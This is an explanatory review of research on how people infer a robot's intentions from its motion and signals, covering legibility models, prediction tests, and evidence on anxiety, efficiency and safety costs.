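# Why people need to understand what a robot intends, and what it costs when they cannot

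## What it means to understand a robot's intentions

A long-standing problem in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work, move and communicate in the same space, is how a person can tell what a robot is about to do. A factory arm, a delivery robot in a corridor and a care robot on a hospital ward all choose their next movement with software that the people around them cannot see, so those people have to guess from what they can observe. Researchers argue that when people guess wrong or too late, they become anxious, shared work slows, collisions become more likely, and nobody stops the robot in time when it is doing the wrong thing. Anyone deciding whether a particular robot's intentions need to be easier to read has to know how much of that argument is supported by measurements.

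Suppose a person and a robot arm are on opposite sides of a table, building a stack of cups together. Two cups stand in the middle, ten centimetres apart, and the arm starts to move. The person wants a cup too, and has to work out which one the arm is reaching for and roughly when it will get there. If the gripper starts 60 centimetres away and covers the distance at a steady speed in a second and a half, then after half a second it is a third of the way along, and the straight paths to the two cups are still only about three centimetres apart. The person's own hand may already be moving by then, so a correct guess half a second later is not much use.

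In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), participants stacked cups with a robot in a laboratory, and one complained that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab". The robot had guessed wrong about what the person would do. The experiment compared two ways for a robot to predict human choices, and the pairs worked more safely and efficiently when the robot's model accounted for how people respond to risk. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) describes a two-way requirement in which robots have to interpret people, and people have to grasp a robot's action immediately so that their attention stays on the task. The costs discussed here arise when the person cannot read the robot.

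### Legible, predictable and functional motion

A robot's *intention* is what it is set to do next or is trying to achieve. The arm's intention might be to reach for the right-hand cup. For a robot rolling down a corridor, it may be the *passing side*, which is the side, left or right, on which the robot and a person meeting it head-on will pass each other. *Understandable robots* (Hellström and Bensch, 2018) also includes a robot's desires, knowledge, beliefs, emotions, perceptions, capabilities and limitations in what there is to understand about it. Intention is the part that the person at the table needs to understand first. It is also the easiest part to test, because the correct answer is stored in the robot's software.

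*Legibility* is how quickly and correctly a person can infer a robot's intention from its actions. *Predictability* is how well the robot's motion matches what a person who knows its intention expects. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes the two as inferences in opposite directions, with legibility going from action to goal and predictability from goal to action. *Functional motion* is planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions, without regard to what an observer infers.

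A robot can be predictable without being legible, as the two cups show. A person who knows that the arm is going for the right-hand cup will expect a straight reach, so the straight reach is predictable. But someone who doesn't know the goal would be unable to tell for a long time which cup the arm was heading for. A legible arm would swing out to the right early on, further than it needs to, so that after half a second nobody could think it was heading left. Someone who already knew the goal would find that swing a little odd. Functional motion may be neither legible nor predictable. A planner that only has to arrive without hitting anything might lift the elbow high and bring the gripper in from behind because that suits the joints.

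Robohub draws the comparison with handwriting. A friend who knows what the note is about may find a hurried scrawl just as expected, while a stranger cannot read a word. The two properties do coincide when the situation is unambiguous. With a single cup on the table, a straight reach is both expected and clear, which is how people come to assume that one guarantees the other. (Researchers have since put the distinction into a mathematical model that scores a path by how early a watcher could pick out its goal.)

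A robot can also show its intention without changing its path. An *intent signal* is anything added to tell people what the robot will do, such as a light on the gripper, an arrow projected on the floor, text, a spoken phrase or a gesture.

### Why people read goals into movement

All of this relies on people treating a gripper's movement as evidence about a goal, which they do readily and from an early age. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from these states. Part of that ability is what Hellström and Bensch call the principle of rationality, which holds that actions aim at goals, so an observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions.

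The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argued that infants already reason this way, using what they called a "naive theory of rational action". In the best-known experiment, one-year-olds watched an animated circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. After the experimenters removed the barrier, the infants looked longer at the same jump than at a new, straight approach, as if the needless detour surprised them. Robotics has borrowed from this work. *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots* (2019) cites Gergely and Csibra, along with a study in which infants attributed goals to movements that no human body could make. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) cites a finding that ten-month-olds judge how much an agent values a goal by the effort it puts into reaching it.

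The wide swing to the right works because the watcher assumes the robot moves efficiently. The swing would be a wasteful route to the left cup, so the watcher rules that cup out. The same assumption can make functional motion misleading. People judge efficiency largely by what would be easy for a human arm, and the most efficient path for a robot with different joints and a different reach may look roundabout. The watcher then looks for a goal that would justify the detour, though there may not be one.

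People can read a robot this way without believing that it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this strategy the *intentional stance*, which means explaining and predicting a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whatever is going on inside. *The Intentional Stance toward Robots* (Thellman et al., 2017) reports an earlier finding that people were more inclined to share attention with a robot when they treated it as an intentional system.

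Knowing a robot's goal is sometimes not enough to understand its actions. *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (Persiani, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous car taking a passenger to the office. The car detects a traffic jam ahead and turns off the main road without explanation. The passenger knows the goal but doesn't know about the jam, so the turn makes no sense to them.

In joint action, two agents coordinate their movements to get something done together, so each must infer the other's intentions in time to act on them. The psychologists Natalie Sebanz and Günther Knoblich divide the problem into predicting what a partner will do, when, and where. People help each other make these predictions, mostly without meaning to. They grasp the same object differently depending on what they are going to do with it, so a partner can tell from the hand what is coming next. A simple two-finger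 gripper may close in the same way whatever comes next, which gives the partner no such clue. *Human beings and robots*, from the German occupational-safety commission KAN, calls the ability to predict a partner's objective and next action crucial for good teamwork. Good predictions lead to *fluency*, meaning that the actions of person and robot mesh well in time. Researchers measure fluency, for example, by how long each partner stands idle and how much of the work the two do at once.

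Hellström and Bensch built their account of understandable robots on these ideas. They say one agent understands another to the extent that it knows enough about the other's state of mind to interact with it successfully. When understanding fails, the person's picture of the robot's state doesn't match its actual state, and the robot can act to reduce the mismatch. Their example is a car that is not going to slow down as a pedestrian steps toward the road. A car with no theory of mind treats every pedestrian as someone who will cross, while a more capable car estimates whether this one will. An even more capable car also estimates what the pedestrian believes about the car. It infers that the pedestrian expects it to brake, so it honks and flashes its headlights to correct the mistake.

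### The four-part argument and its sources

Researchers in this field argue that a person who cannot understand a robot's intentions faces four problems. The person feels anxious near the robot. They hesitate, wait or reach for the wrong thing, which makes joint work inefficient. They may move into the same space as the robot and collide with it. They also lose control, because they cannot correct a wrong action before recognising it as wrong. This reasoning applies to co-workers, supervisors and *bystanders*, who are people near the robot but neither working with it nor in charge of it.

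Each part of the argument is plausible, but Hellström and Bensch offer a survey of earlier work, a formal definition of understanding and a model of interaction, and their abstract mentions no experiment on people. Kumar's doctoral proposal, *Understandable Robots* (2022), which has almost the same title, repeats most of the argument and cites a source for each harmful consequence, so readers can trace the claims.

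The citation for anxiety is to 2006 work by Tatsuya Nomura, a researcher in media informatics. Nomura, Kanda and colleagues (2004) had already begun to develop scales for negative attitudes and anxiety toward robots, and their 2006 paper, "Measurement of anxiety toward robots", presented a scale for anxiety. The HRI Scale Database's *Robot Anxiety Scale (RAS)* (2024) lists it as an 11-item questionnaire and defines robot anxiety as anxiety or fear that keeps people from interacting with robots that can communicate, especially one to one. One of the scale's three parts covers worry about how a robot behaves, so the questionnaire could detect an effect of unreadable motion if there were one. But developing a questionnaire does not show what causes high scores on it.

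Nomura's group later ran experiments. In one, people met a humanoid robot, greeted it, told it about themselves and touched it. The researchers tested whether people with more negative attitudes and more anxiety avoided communicating with it, and found a relationship. That result concerns differences between people. The researchers did not compare an easily read robot with a hard-to-read one, so the work cannot support the claim that unreadable intentions make people anxious. The scale is still in use, and *Robot Anxiety Scale (RAS)* (Akmaev and Kornienko, 2025) adapts it for Russian medical students and healthcare workers.

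The citations for inefficiency are better, but they still don't fully support the claim. *Understandable Robots* cites Gielniak and Thomaz (2011), among others. They gave a robot anticipatory motion, which puts the informative part of a gesture earlier, and people recognised sooner what the robot was going to do. This measures legibility, which doesn't necessarily make joint work faster. If the robot is the slower partner, for instance, a person may recognise its intention early and gain nothing. An older experiment by Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005), *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, came closer to measuring inefficiency itself. Untrained people guided a robot through a physical task by speech and gesture, and questionnaires and video provided evidence that the robot's implicit nonverbal cues helped.

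The citations behind the claim about collisions are circular. The proposal cites Hellström and Bensch, whose paper presents a model of interaction and does not measure collisions. Other papers make the claim in a more alarming form. *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (2017) states in its introduction that misaligned intentions between robots and their human co-workers have led to at least four deaths. It uses this statement to motivate a new interface and supports it with a single reference. To count as evidence about legibility, the statement would need an account of what each worker could see, what they expected the robot to do, and whether a clearer sign of its intention would have changed anything, because a person can also die when a guard is open or a sensor fails.

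Loss of control is the cost with the weakest support. The proposal's version of the argument leaves it out and ends with lost trust, which is a different problem. A person who distrusts a robot may watch it closely and stop it early, while a person with *over-trust*, who relies on the robot or its signals more than their reliability warrants, may fail to intervene. Singh, Baranwal and colleagues (2020) give a reason to study the matter in *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams*, where they write that supervisors need to be sure that robots are carrying out the intended plan. Their experiment measured how well people understood three talking robots by asking what the robots were doing with objects on a table, and it did not require anyone to stop one.

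Singh and colleagues also assert that understandable robots improve user experience and make people feel safer. The supporting work, *On Interaction Quality in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bensch, Jevtić and Hellström, 2017), offers a way to combine several performance measures into one score. Researchers could use that score to test the assertion, but the scoring method alone is not evidence for it. Hellström and Bensch are also Singh's co-authors, Bensch co-advised Kumar's proposal, and Hellström supervised Persiani's thesis. Much of the repetition therefore comes from one circle of collaborators and should not count as independent confirmation.

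*Enhancing Robot Understandability* (Kumar, Edan and Bensch, 2026) describes an exploratory study with 36 participants. The smaller the discrepancy between the robot's state of mind and the person's, the more efficient and successful the interaction was, even when the robot's instructions were short or vague. This is direct data on how misunderstanding a robot affects an interaction. But "discrepancy" in the study covers far more than intention, and the robot was giving instructions, so we can infer little from the result about whether a person can predict a robot arm's next reach.

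### What a convincing experiment has to hold constant

To show that unreadable intentions cause one of these costs, an experiment has to change only how readable the robot's intention is, keeping the robot, its speed and its distance from the person the same. Speed and distance affect people by themselves. *But where are you going* reviews studies in which faster robot movements raised people's ratings of workload and anxiety, especially when the robot was close. If a slow robot with a clear signal makes people calmer than a fast one without it, the difference may be due entirely to speed.

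The condition is hard to meet because the wide swing toward the right-hand cup is a longer path than the straight reach. If it is 20 percent longer, the arm must either take 20 percent more time or move 20 percent faster, and the swing may also bring it nearer to the person. An experimenter cannot hold all of these fixed and has to report which ones changed. Intent signals such as a light avoid this problem, since the motion can stay identical, but a light may reassure or distract people simply by being there. A fairer comparison uses a light in both conditions but has it indicate the goal in only one.

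The experimenter also needs to check that people identified the intention sooner or more often in the readable condition. Without that check, a finding of no difference in anxiety or speed could just mean that the motion designed to be legible was no easier to read. The experimenter also needs to measure the specific consequence being studied. *Perceived safety*, how safe a person feels near the robot, can differ from actual safety, so a questionnaire about feeling safe cannot replace a count of collisions.

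## Testing whether people can tell what a robot will do

A prediction test measures how well people can read a robot's intention. The experimenter lists the intentions the robot could have, shows people part of an action, asks them what the robot will do next, and compares their answers with what it was set to do. With the arm and the two cups, the experimenter films the arm reaching for each cup, stops each film before the gripper arrives, and asks viewers which cup the arm is reaching for.

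The basic result is accuracy, the share of viewers who name the right cup. The experimenter also records how long viewers take to answer correctly. In many tests, viewers rate their confidence too, usually from 1 to 7. Accuracy counts all wrong answers the same, but someone who is wrong and unsure can hold their hand back, while someone who is wrong and sure will reach into the arm's path.

If viewers stop a film of the robot as soon as they think they know its goal, their timing depends partly on how cautious they are. A motion can seem quick to read only because people guessed early and badly. In an experiment at RWTH Aachen University, Kuz asked participants to predict where a virtual gantry robot would place an object, and recorded errors as well as times. Participants answered faster and made fewer errors when the robot sped up and slowed down as a human hand does than when it moved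 at constant speed. Other experimenters avoid the problem by stopping the film at fixed points, say a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and counting the correct answers at each.

The score expected from blind guessing depends on the number of possible answers. It is 50 percent with two cups and about 17 percent with six options. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two targets a few dozen pixels apart on a screen. Twenty participants steered a dot toward one of them while software helped, and halfway through each trial the program paused and asked which target the software had inferred. When the software helped along the shortest path, participants were right in 54 of 100 trials, so they learned almost nothing from its motion. With two versions of legible assistance, they were right in 96 and 99. These participants knew which target they wanted,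 so some may have answered correctly by noticing that the software agreed with them, which a stranger watching an arm cannot do. Liu and colleagues also ran a version with a real arm, but they left out the midpoint question because stopping the arm would have interrupted the interaction and made it less safe.

The list of answers also needs an option such as "neither" or "no answer". Without one, a viewer who thinks the arm has broken down, or is about to knock both cups over, will still pick the left or right cup, and about half of those picks will be scored as correct by chance. If the goal is the same in every film, each version of the motion needs its own group of viewers, because people who have seen one version to the end already know the answer.

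### A model of the watcher's guess

Researchers also want to calculate how legible a motion is before anyone has watched it. They usually start from the model in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), which is built on the principle of rational action. The model assumes that the watcher expects the robot to take an efficient path to its goal, which in the simplest case means a short one. For each possible goal, the watcher combines the path so far with the best way to complete it, then compares the total with the best path from the start. The bigger the detour the robot would have made to reach a goal, the less plausible that goal becomes.

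In the notation of probability, legible motion makes P(goal | path) as large as possible, which is the probability of the robot's true goal given the path so far. Predictable motion maximises P(path | goal), the probability of the path given the goal. Bayes' rule connects the two, because P(goal | path) is proportional to P(path | goal) × P(goal), where P(goal) is how likely the watcher thought that goal was before the robot moved. The model also assumes that paths become exponentially less probable as they get costlier. A slightly roundabout path is then a little surprising, and a very roundabout one is close to impossible. With length as the cost, this gives

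P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−k × extra distance)

The extra distance is the length of the path so far plus the straight-line distance from there to the goal, minus the straight-line distance from the start to the goal. The number k sets how strongly the watcher expects the robot to be efficient.

Suppose the gripper starts at (0, 0) and the goals are A at (−0.2, 1) and B at (0.2, 1), all in metres. Let k be 10 and let both goals be equally likely initially. Each goal is 1.020 metres from the start. The robot moves straight towards B. At (0.08, 0.4) it has travelled 0.408 metres and has 0.612 left, so the extra distance for B is zero. A is 0.662 metres from there, which brings the total for A to 1.070 and the extra distance to 0.050. The weights are exp(0) = 1 for B and exp(−0.50) = 0.605 for A. Belief in B is therefore 1 divided by 1.605, or about 62 percent.

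Now the robot goes first to (0.2, 0.4), which is directly in line with B, and then straight ahead. At that point it has travelled 0.447 metres and is 0.6 metres from B, so the extra distance for B is 0.027 metres. A is 0.721 metres away, for a total of 1.168 metres and an extra distance of 0.149. The weights are 0.760 for B and 0.226 for A, so the watcher's belief in B is about 77 percent. The whole path is 2.7 percent longer than the straight one, so less than three centimetres of extra travel makes the watcher 15 percentage points surer of B. Someone who already knew the goal would find the bent path only 0.76 times as probable as the straight one, so it is less predictable.

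These percentages depend on the watcher as well as the path. A watcher who expects less efficiency, with a k of 5, would reach only 56 percent on the straight path and 65 percent on the bent one. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses the inverse of k to represent inattention, so a very distracted pedestrian's beliefs stay close to an even split. Prior expectations matter too. A co-worker who has seen the arm go for A four times out of five starts at 20 percent for B. With k back at 10, the co-worker reaches 29 percent on the straight path and 46 percent on the bent one, and so still expects A at this point on either path.

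To score a whole motion, the model averages the belief in the true goal from start to finish, with the most weight on the beginning and none on the very end. Any reach becomes obvious as the gripper arrives, and without the weights that late certainty would count as much as an early hint. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses this score, with path length as the cost function. The methods for producing legible motion have changed more. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes planners that learn it by trial and error, or with a second model trained to predict what people will guess.

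The formula ignores which way the gripper is moving, which people surely take into account. The distance already travelled is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels when the watcher compares A with B, and the belief depends only on where the gripper is now. The formula would give B a probability of 77 percent whether the gripper was passing through (0.2, 0.4) on its way outward or swinging back toward A through the same point.

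### The experiment on the model

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes the original experiment in detail. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reached for the right-hand object of two, either directly or by swinging out to the right. They slowed the videos down so that differences in reaction time would matter less, and cropped out the person's head so that viewers couldn't follow the eyes.

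One set of participants judged legibility by stopping the film as soon as they thought they knew the robot's goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The swinging reach averaged 6.75 and the direct reach 5.73. Someone answering at random times without watching would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two reaches was statistically significant (p = .019), but scores varied far more from person to person than between the two motions, and the type of motion explained only about 2 percent of the variation.

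Every viewer would have guessed correctly by the end of the movement, but scoring a wrong answer as zero ignores this. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the chance of a correct guess at each moment, starting from an even chance and ending at certainty. It was higher for the swinging reach throughout. The advantage was clear for the dot and HERB but weaker for the person. Viewers of the human reach were mostly right but waited longer before answering, perhaps because even slightly odd human movements make people hesitate.

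The other participants judged predictability. They knew the goal, drew the path they expected, watched the film and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. The direct reach scored 0.8 points higher on average, again with a small effect. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the prediction held for the dot and the person. The p-value printed for the person is 0.28, which would not be significant, so either the number or the conclusion contains an error. The prediction failed for HERB, whose swinging reach matched expectations at least as well as the direct one.

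To find out why, they asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the same route because a robot would be more careful than a person. The third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, along two straight segments. The fourth thought it would grasp from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

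This is a serious difficulty in using the model on a real robot. The formula works if the designer knows what the watcher regards as efficient. That is the shortest line for a dot on a screen, but for a machine with unfamiliar joints it may differ for every watcher. Dragan and Srinivasa blame the small effects mainly on this.

### When exaggeration backfires

Under the formula, a wider swing always scores better. If the arm in the worked example goes out to (0.4, 0.4) before turning toward B, belief in B rises to about 90 percent, and the path being 17 percent longer does not lower that figure. But a person at the table might reasonably wonder whether the arm is reaching for a cup at all.

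Dragan and Srinivasa looked for the point where this starts to happen. They had their planner exaggerate a dot's path in seven steps, beginning with the direct path, and 297 people stopped the films when they knew the goal. Scores rose up to the fourth step and then levelled off, without the drop the researchers had expected for the most extreme path. But people watching that path either answered almost at once or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the motion was confusing.

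So they ran a follow-up in which 90 people watched the first half of a film, then named the goal, rated their confidence, and said how far they believed that the dot was heading for neither object. People were more confident and more often right with the moderate path than with the direct or the extreme one, and belief in "neither" was clearly higher for the extreme path. An experimenter who had only let viewers stop the film themselves would have missed this problem and concluded that extreme exaggeration was harmless.

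Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) found in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* that exaggeration can mislead people. They first filmed 14 participants reaching for one of two bottles, once while the experimenter ignored them and once while he watched and the participants tried to make their choice clear. In the second case, participants took longer (750 milliseconds against 650), opened their hand to its widest earlier in the reach, and often changed their grip, for example by taking the bottle from the top. They rarely bent the path of their reach noticeably.

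The researchers then gave a simulated arm every combination of these four cues, including exaggeration. Thirty people watched films of 96 reaches and pressed the space bar when they were sure of the target. The score was the fraction of the film that had played when they answered correctly, or 1 if they were wrong, so lower was better. Reaches without any cue averaged 0.533, and exaggerated reaches averaged 0.629. Exaggeration worsened scores unless the grip also changed, and the best score, 0.444, came from using all four cues together.

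Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the set-up explains the result. Viewers watched from one position on a flat screen, which made depth hard to judge, and the arm only swung away from the other object in the horizontal plane. In one of the layouts, the objects stood one behind the other, and such a swing may be hard to interpret from the front. If they are right, the problem is with exaggerated motion seen from particular viewpoints rather than with exaggeration in general, although a real co-worker also sees the robot from a particular viewpoint.

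Their score also favours slow motion. If a viewer needs one second to recognise the target, that is half of a two-second film but only 40 percent of a film lasting two and a half seconds. A slower reach can therefore score as more legible even though the viewer took just as long, and the time in seconds is what matters to someone working next to the arm. This flaw doesn't explain the bad result for exaggeration alone, but it makes the benefit of the slower reaches uncertain.

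### Different tests, different winners

A designer who cannot test every new motion on people might rely on a computed score instead. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten scoring methods from six earlier papers with people's guesses about the robot's goal. Researchers who propose such a method usually film the motion it produces and one alternative to the same goal, then show that people read their motion better. This tests very little of what the robot might do. Wallkotter and colleagues designed eight reaches by hand, independently of any method, and filmed a real arm performing them with three coloured objects in front of it. They cut each film at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. About 80 people saw each reach, 640 in all, and chose one of the objects or "no answer".

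People generally did better the more they saw, but not always. One reach that the researchers had made confusing on purpose misled viewers early on, and so did another that they had not meant to be confusing. For a third, accuracy dipped at the halfway point and then recovered, so a test that cut the motion only there would have made it look worse than it was.

The computed scores agreed only moderately with people, with rank correlations of around 0.5 in size, and some correlations had the wrong sign. Several methods subtract points for a long path to stop the robot from wandering. But viewers guess better when they have seen more of a path, so in this test those methods' scores were lowest for the films from which people guessed best. The one method that agreed closely with people uses their guesses as its input, and a designer who already has those guesses doesn't need a formula.

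In a second experiment, 102 people watched the first half of two simulated reaches, each person from one of three angles. The angle affected how many guessed correctly, but eight of the ten methods ignore it. The 2013 formula had done about as well as the others on the first set of films. On the second set, it rated the straight reach as more legible, while people found the other one easier to read. With only two reaches, a method that ignores the angle can only rank one above the other, so this is weak evidence of how good the formula is in general. It does mean that a ranking from one table, camera and set of objects may not hold for another. The method that did best overall without human guesses used the gripper's direction of movement relative to the goal, which the path-length formula ignores.

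### Signals on a four-legged robot

The same kind of test works for intent signals. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people videos of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The videos showed it at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. Each person watched ten of the 78 clips, each about ten seconds long, and chose what the robot would do next from six answers: turn left, turn right, go straight, give way to the pedestrian, stop or stay put, or do something else. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were in their answer and how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

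Within each scenario, the robot's basic route stayed the same and only the signals changed. The body signals were leaning or pointing an arm toward a turn, stretching forward before moving ahead, and bowing, crouching or sitting to give way. Lights on a display showed left, right or yielding. Text and audio announced the action in a short phrase, such as "turning left". Some clips combined signals that either agreed or contradicted each other.

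Without any signal, accuracy was about 14 percent, no better than the roughly 17 percent expected from guessing among six answers. Body motion raised accuracy to 44 percent, lights to 58, audio to 82 and text to 88. People who saw no signal still rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7 on average, above the middle of the scale. Spot would therefore have scored passably without any signal in a survey that asked people only whether they felt they understood it.

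The 14 percent may come from a reasonable but wrong rule rather than from blind guessing. People who watch a robot walking straight have good reason to answer that it will continue straight, and if it then turns, they score worse than chance. This would fit the confidence ratings better, since people who rely on such a rule don't feel that they are guessing. The distinction matters for pedestrians, because someone who knows they are guessing may wait to see which way the robot goes, while someone who feels sure may not.

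With body motion, accuracy tripled but confidence fell to about 4.2. Cohen and colleagues take this to mean that the movements carried information but did not strike people as reliable. Some doubt was appropriate, since people were still right less than half the time. Confidence was above 5.5 for text and audio. Combinations of text, audio and lights that agreed raised it to about 6.1, but did not make people more accurate than the best single signals did.

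Trust hardly changed with accuracy. It averaged about 4.5 without a signal and a little over 5 with text or audio, and the differences were not statistically significant. Confidence was lower when signals contradicted each other than when they agreed, especially when the body contradicted another channel, but it was no lower than with no signal. A trust questionnaire would have missed nearly everything learned from the prediction question.

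The high scores for text and audio likely overstate how well those signals work. The phrase "turning left" is so close to the answer "turn left" that a viewer could match the two without thinking about the robot, and the researchers had enlarged the display to make it easy to see in every clip. They had not optimised the body motions for legibility, so better-designed motions might score higher than 44 percent. They also did not record answer times, so the test measured whether people understood the signals, but not whether they would have understood them early enough to step aside.

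### Watching a video and standing next to a robot

Cohen and colleagues warn that video may overestimate how well explicit signals work in person. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*. Their wheeled robot gave five messages, including that it was about to turn, that it needed attention and that something had gone wrong. It used either its lights or a small humanoid on top that gestured and spoke. Ninety-seven people judged the messages from online videos, and 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich judged them from the real robot. The average share of correct answers was 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum, and the gap was largest for the lights.

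Some of that drop may come from the procedure. The online viewers and the museum visitors were different people, the online viewers could replay a clip, and the visitors took part in groups of 5 to 30, so not everyone had the same view. On the other hand, the researchers screened off the area to reduce distractions, and the visitors' only task was to watch the robot and answer questions. People in a warehouse or on a pavement would be busier, and nobody would tell them that a message was coming.

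Goyal and colleagues raise another objection, which also applies to the museum. People in most legibility tests watch from a fixed spot with their full attention on the robot, whereas a pedestrian is walking, may be looking at a phone, and has to adjust to the robot while it adjusts to them. If the pedestrian steps left, the robot may change its plan, so the experimenter can't decide on a single correct answer in advance.

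## Measuring whether an unreadable robot makes people anxious

A low score on a prediction test doesn't establish that a robot makes people anxious, because a person can misread a robot and stay calm. Researchers have to measure anxiety separately. They then have to rule out the robot's speed and closeness as causes of any anxiety they find, since people can be afraid of a robot even when they know exactly what it will do next.

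### What each measure picks up

Researchers usually measure anxiety by asking participants about it. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* (Hopko, Wang and Mehta, 2022) reviewed 61 experiments in which people shared a workspace with a robot. Fifteen dealt with anxiety, and in nine of those the participants reported it themselves. One used the Robot Anxiety Scale that Nomura's group developed, and two used the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a general psychological questionnaire. The most common choice was a simple rating of fear and surprise.

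People usually fill in such a questionnaire after several minutes of work, so someone who flinched twice but was otherwise relaxed may report feeling fine. Ratings also tend to cluster at the calm end. *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 56 people sorted objects opposite a robot arm and rated their fear from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much"). Average ratings at the three speeds tested were between 1.18 and 1.67. With averages this close to the minimum, a more readable robot could barely lower the score.

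Perceived safety and trust overlap with anxiety, but questionnaires about them don't measure anxiety itself. A worker may be convinced that a robot arm will stop before it touches anyone and still tense up whenever it swings past.

Skin conductance gives a reading for a single moment. When the sympathetic nervous system prepares the body for action, the palms sweat slightly, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. *SRL Proxemics* (2026) used this to study robot arms worn on the body. It took the five seconds before each arm movement as a baseline and looked for the highest response between one and five seconds after the movement began. This works when movements are a few seconds apart, but in continuous work the responses overlap.

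A rise in skin conductance shows arousal, which could be fear, surprise or excitement. Skin conductance also rises when something is close. *Differential Physiological Responses to Proxemic and Facial Threats in Virtual Avatar Interactions* (2025), which used virtual people, not robots, found larger responses when a figure stood directly in front of the participant than while it was approaching. If a hard-to-read robot also comes nearer, skin conductance will therefore probably rise whether or not legibility matters.

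Heart measurements are less consistent. Hopko's review includes one experiment in which stress changed heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, and another in which it did not. Haney and colleagues cite a 2024 assembly experiment in which neither heart-rate variability nor skin conductance changed with the robot's size or speed. The heart also speeds up with physical effort, so a worker who has to reach further around a robot may look stressed on the recording.

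Researchers can also watch whether people lean back, step away or move their hands along a wider path. This method doesn't depend on people noticing or admitting their unease, but keeping away from a moving machine may simply be sensible. In his doctoral thesis at Aalborg University, *Human-Robot Trust Assessment From Physical Apprehension Signals*, Hald (2021) tried to infer falling trust from such movements. Across several experiments, he found no consistent relation between how far people moved away and how much they said they trusted the robot.

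### Discomfort with irregular movement

*Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios* (Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) is the best attempt to isolate uncertainty. Participants sat at a table and repeatedly slid a stylus from a starting point to a line 15 centimetres away, in time with beeps. Next to the hand, a robot arm moved a padded stick sideways toward the hand's straight path and back. In the regular pattern, the stick came right up to that path every time. In two irregular patterns, it stopped short by a distance that varied from one movement to the next, up to 4 centimetres in one pattern and up to 8 in the other.

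The researchers chose these patterns to distinguish uncertainty from three other possible causes of discomfort. If closeness bothers people, the regular pattern should be the worst, since the stick came nearest on average in that pattern. The regular pattern should also be the worst if speed bothers them, because the stick travelled further and so spent more time at its top speed, which was the same in every pattern. If the range of movement matters, all three patterns should be equally bad, because the stick stayed within the same 14 centimetres in each. The most irregular pattern should be the worst only if uncertainty is the cause.

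Among the 18 people with usable data, the hand veered away from the robot by an average of 41 millimetres in the regular pattern, 53 in the moderately irregular pattern and 60 in the most irregular. The difference between the regular and most irregular patterns was statistically significant (p = .04). Since the most irregular stick was on average slower and further away, neither speed nor closeness can explain why people gave it more room.

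It is less certain that those extra 18 millimetres indicate anxiety. Participants' ratings of their anxiety, happiness and control did not differ significantly across the patterns, and neither pulse nor muscle activity showed a clear trend. Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues treat the veering as discomfort because people who veered more also reported more anxiety, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the two measures share about 6 percent of their variation. Someone who can't tell where a stick will stop has a practical reason to leave more space, even without being frightened. The researchers had also tried a version with a single point as the target, but dropped it because it didn't produce enough discomfort. The effect therefore comes from a task in which people could move away without doing the job any worse.

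In an experiment from Toyohashi University of Technology, participants' ratings of their feelings agreed with their skin conductance. Matsubara, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Emotions and Physiological Responses During Collision Avoidance with a Virtual Autonomous Mobile Robot*, had people walk to a destination in virtual reality while a robot came toward them. Participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant and how aroused they felt after each meeting, and sensors on the palm recorded skin conductance.

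At first the robot always drove straight, starting from the front, the left or the right. The direction made no difference, and people's arousal faded over repeated meetings. In a further experiment, the robot sometimes drove straight, sometimes stayed still, and sometimes stopped suddenly and set off again. People found the stop-and-go movement significantly more unpleasant than the other two behaviours, and their arousal ratings and skin conductance were both higher. The responses did not fade with repetition in this experiment.

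A robot that stops on the way is slower overall than one that doesn't, so average speed is an unlikely explanation here too. But the restart is a sudden acceleration in front of a person who is trying to get past, and it might startle people even if they knew it was coming. There was no comparison with a robot that stops and restarts at the same point in every trial. That robot would accelerate just as sharply, but after a few meetings everyone would know when to expect it. If people relaxed around that robot and not around the irregular one, uncertainty would be the cause.

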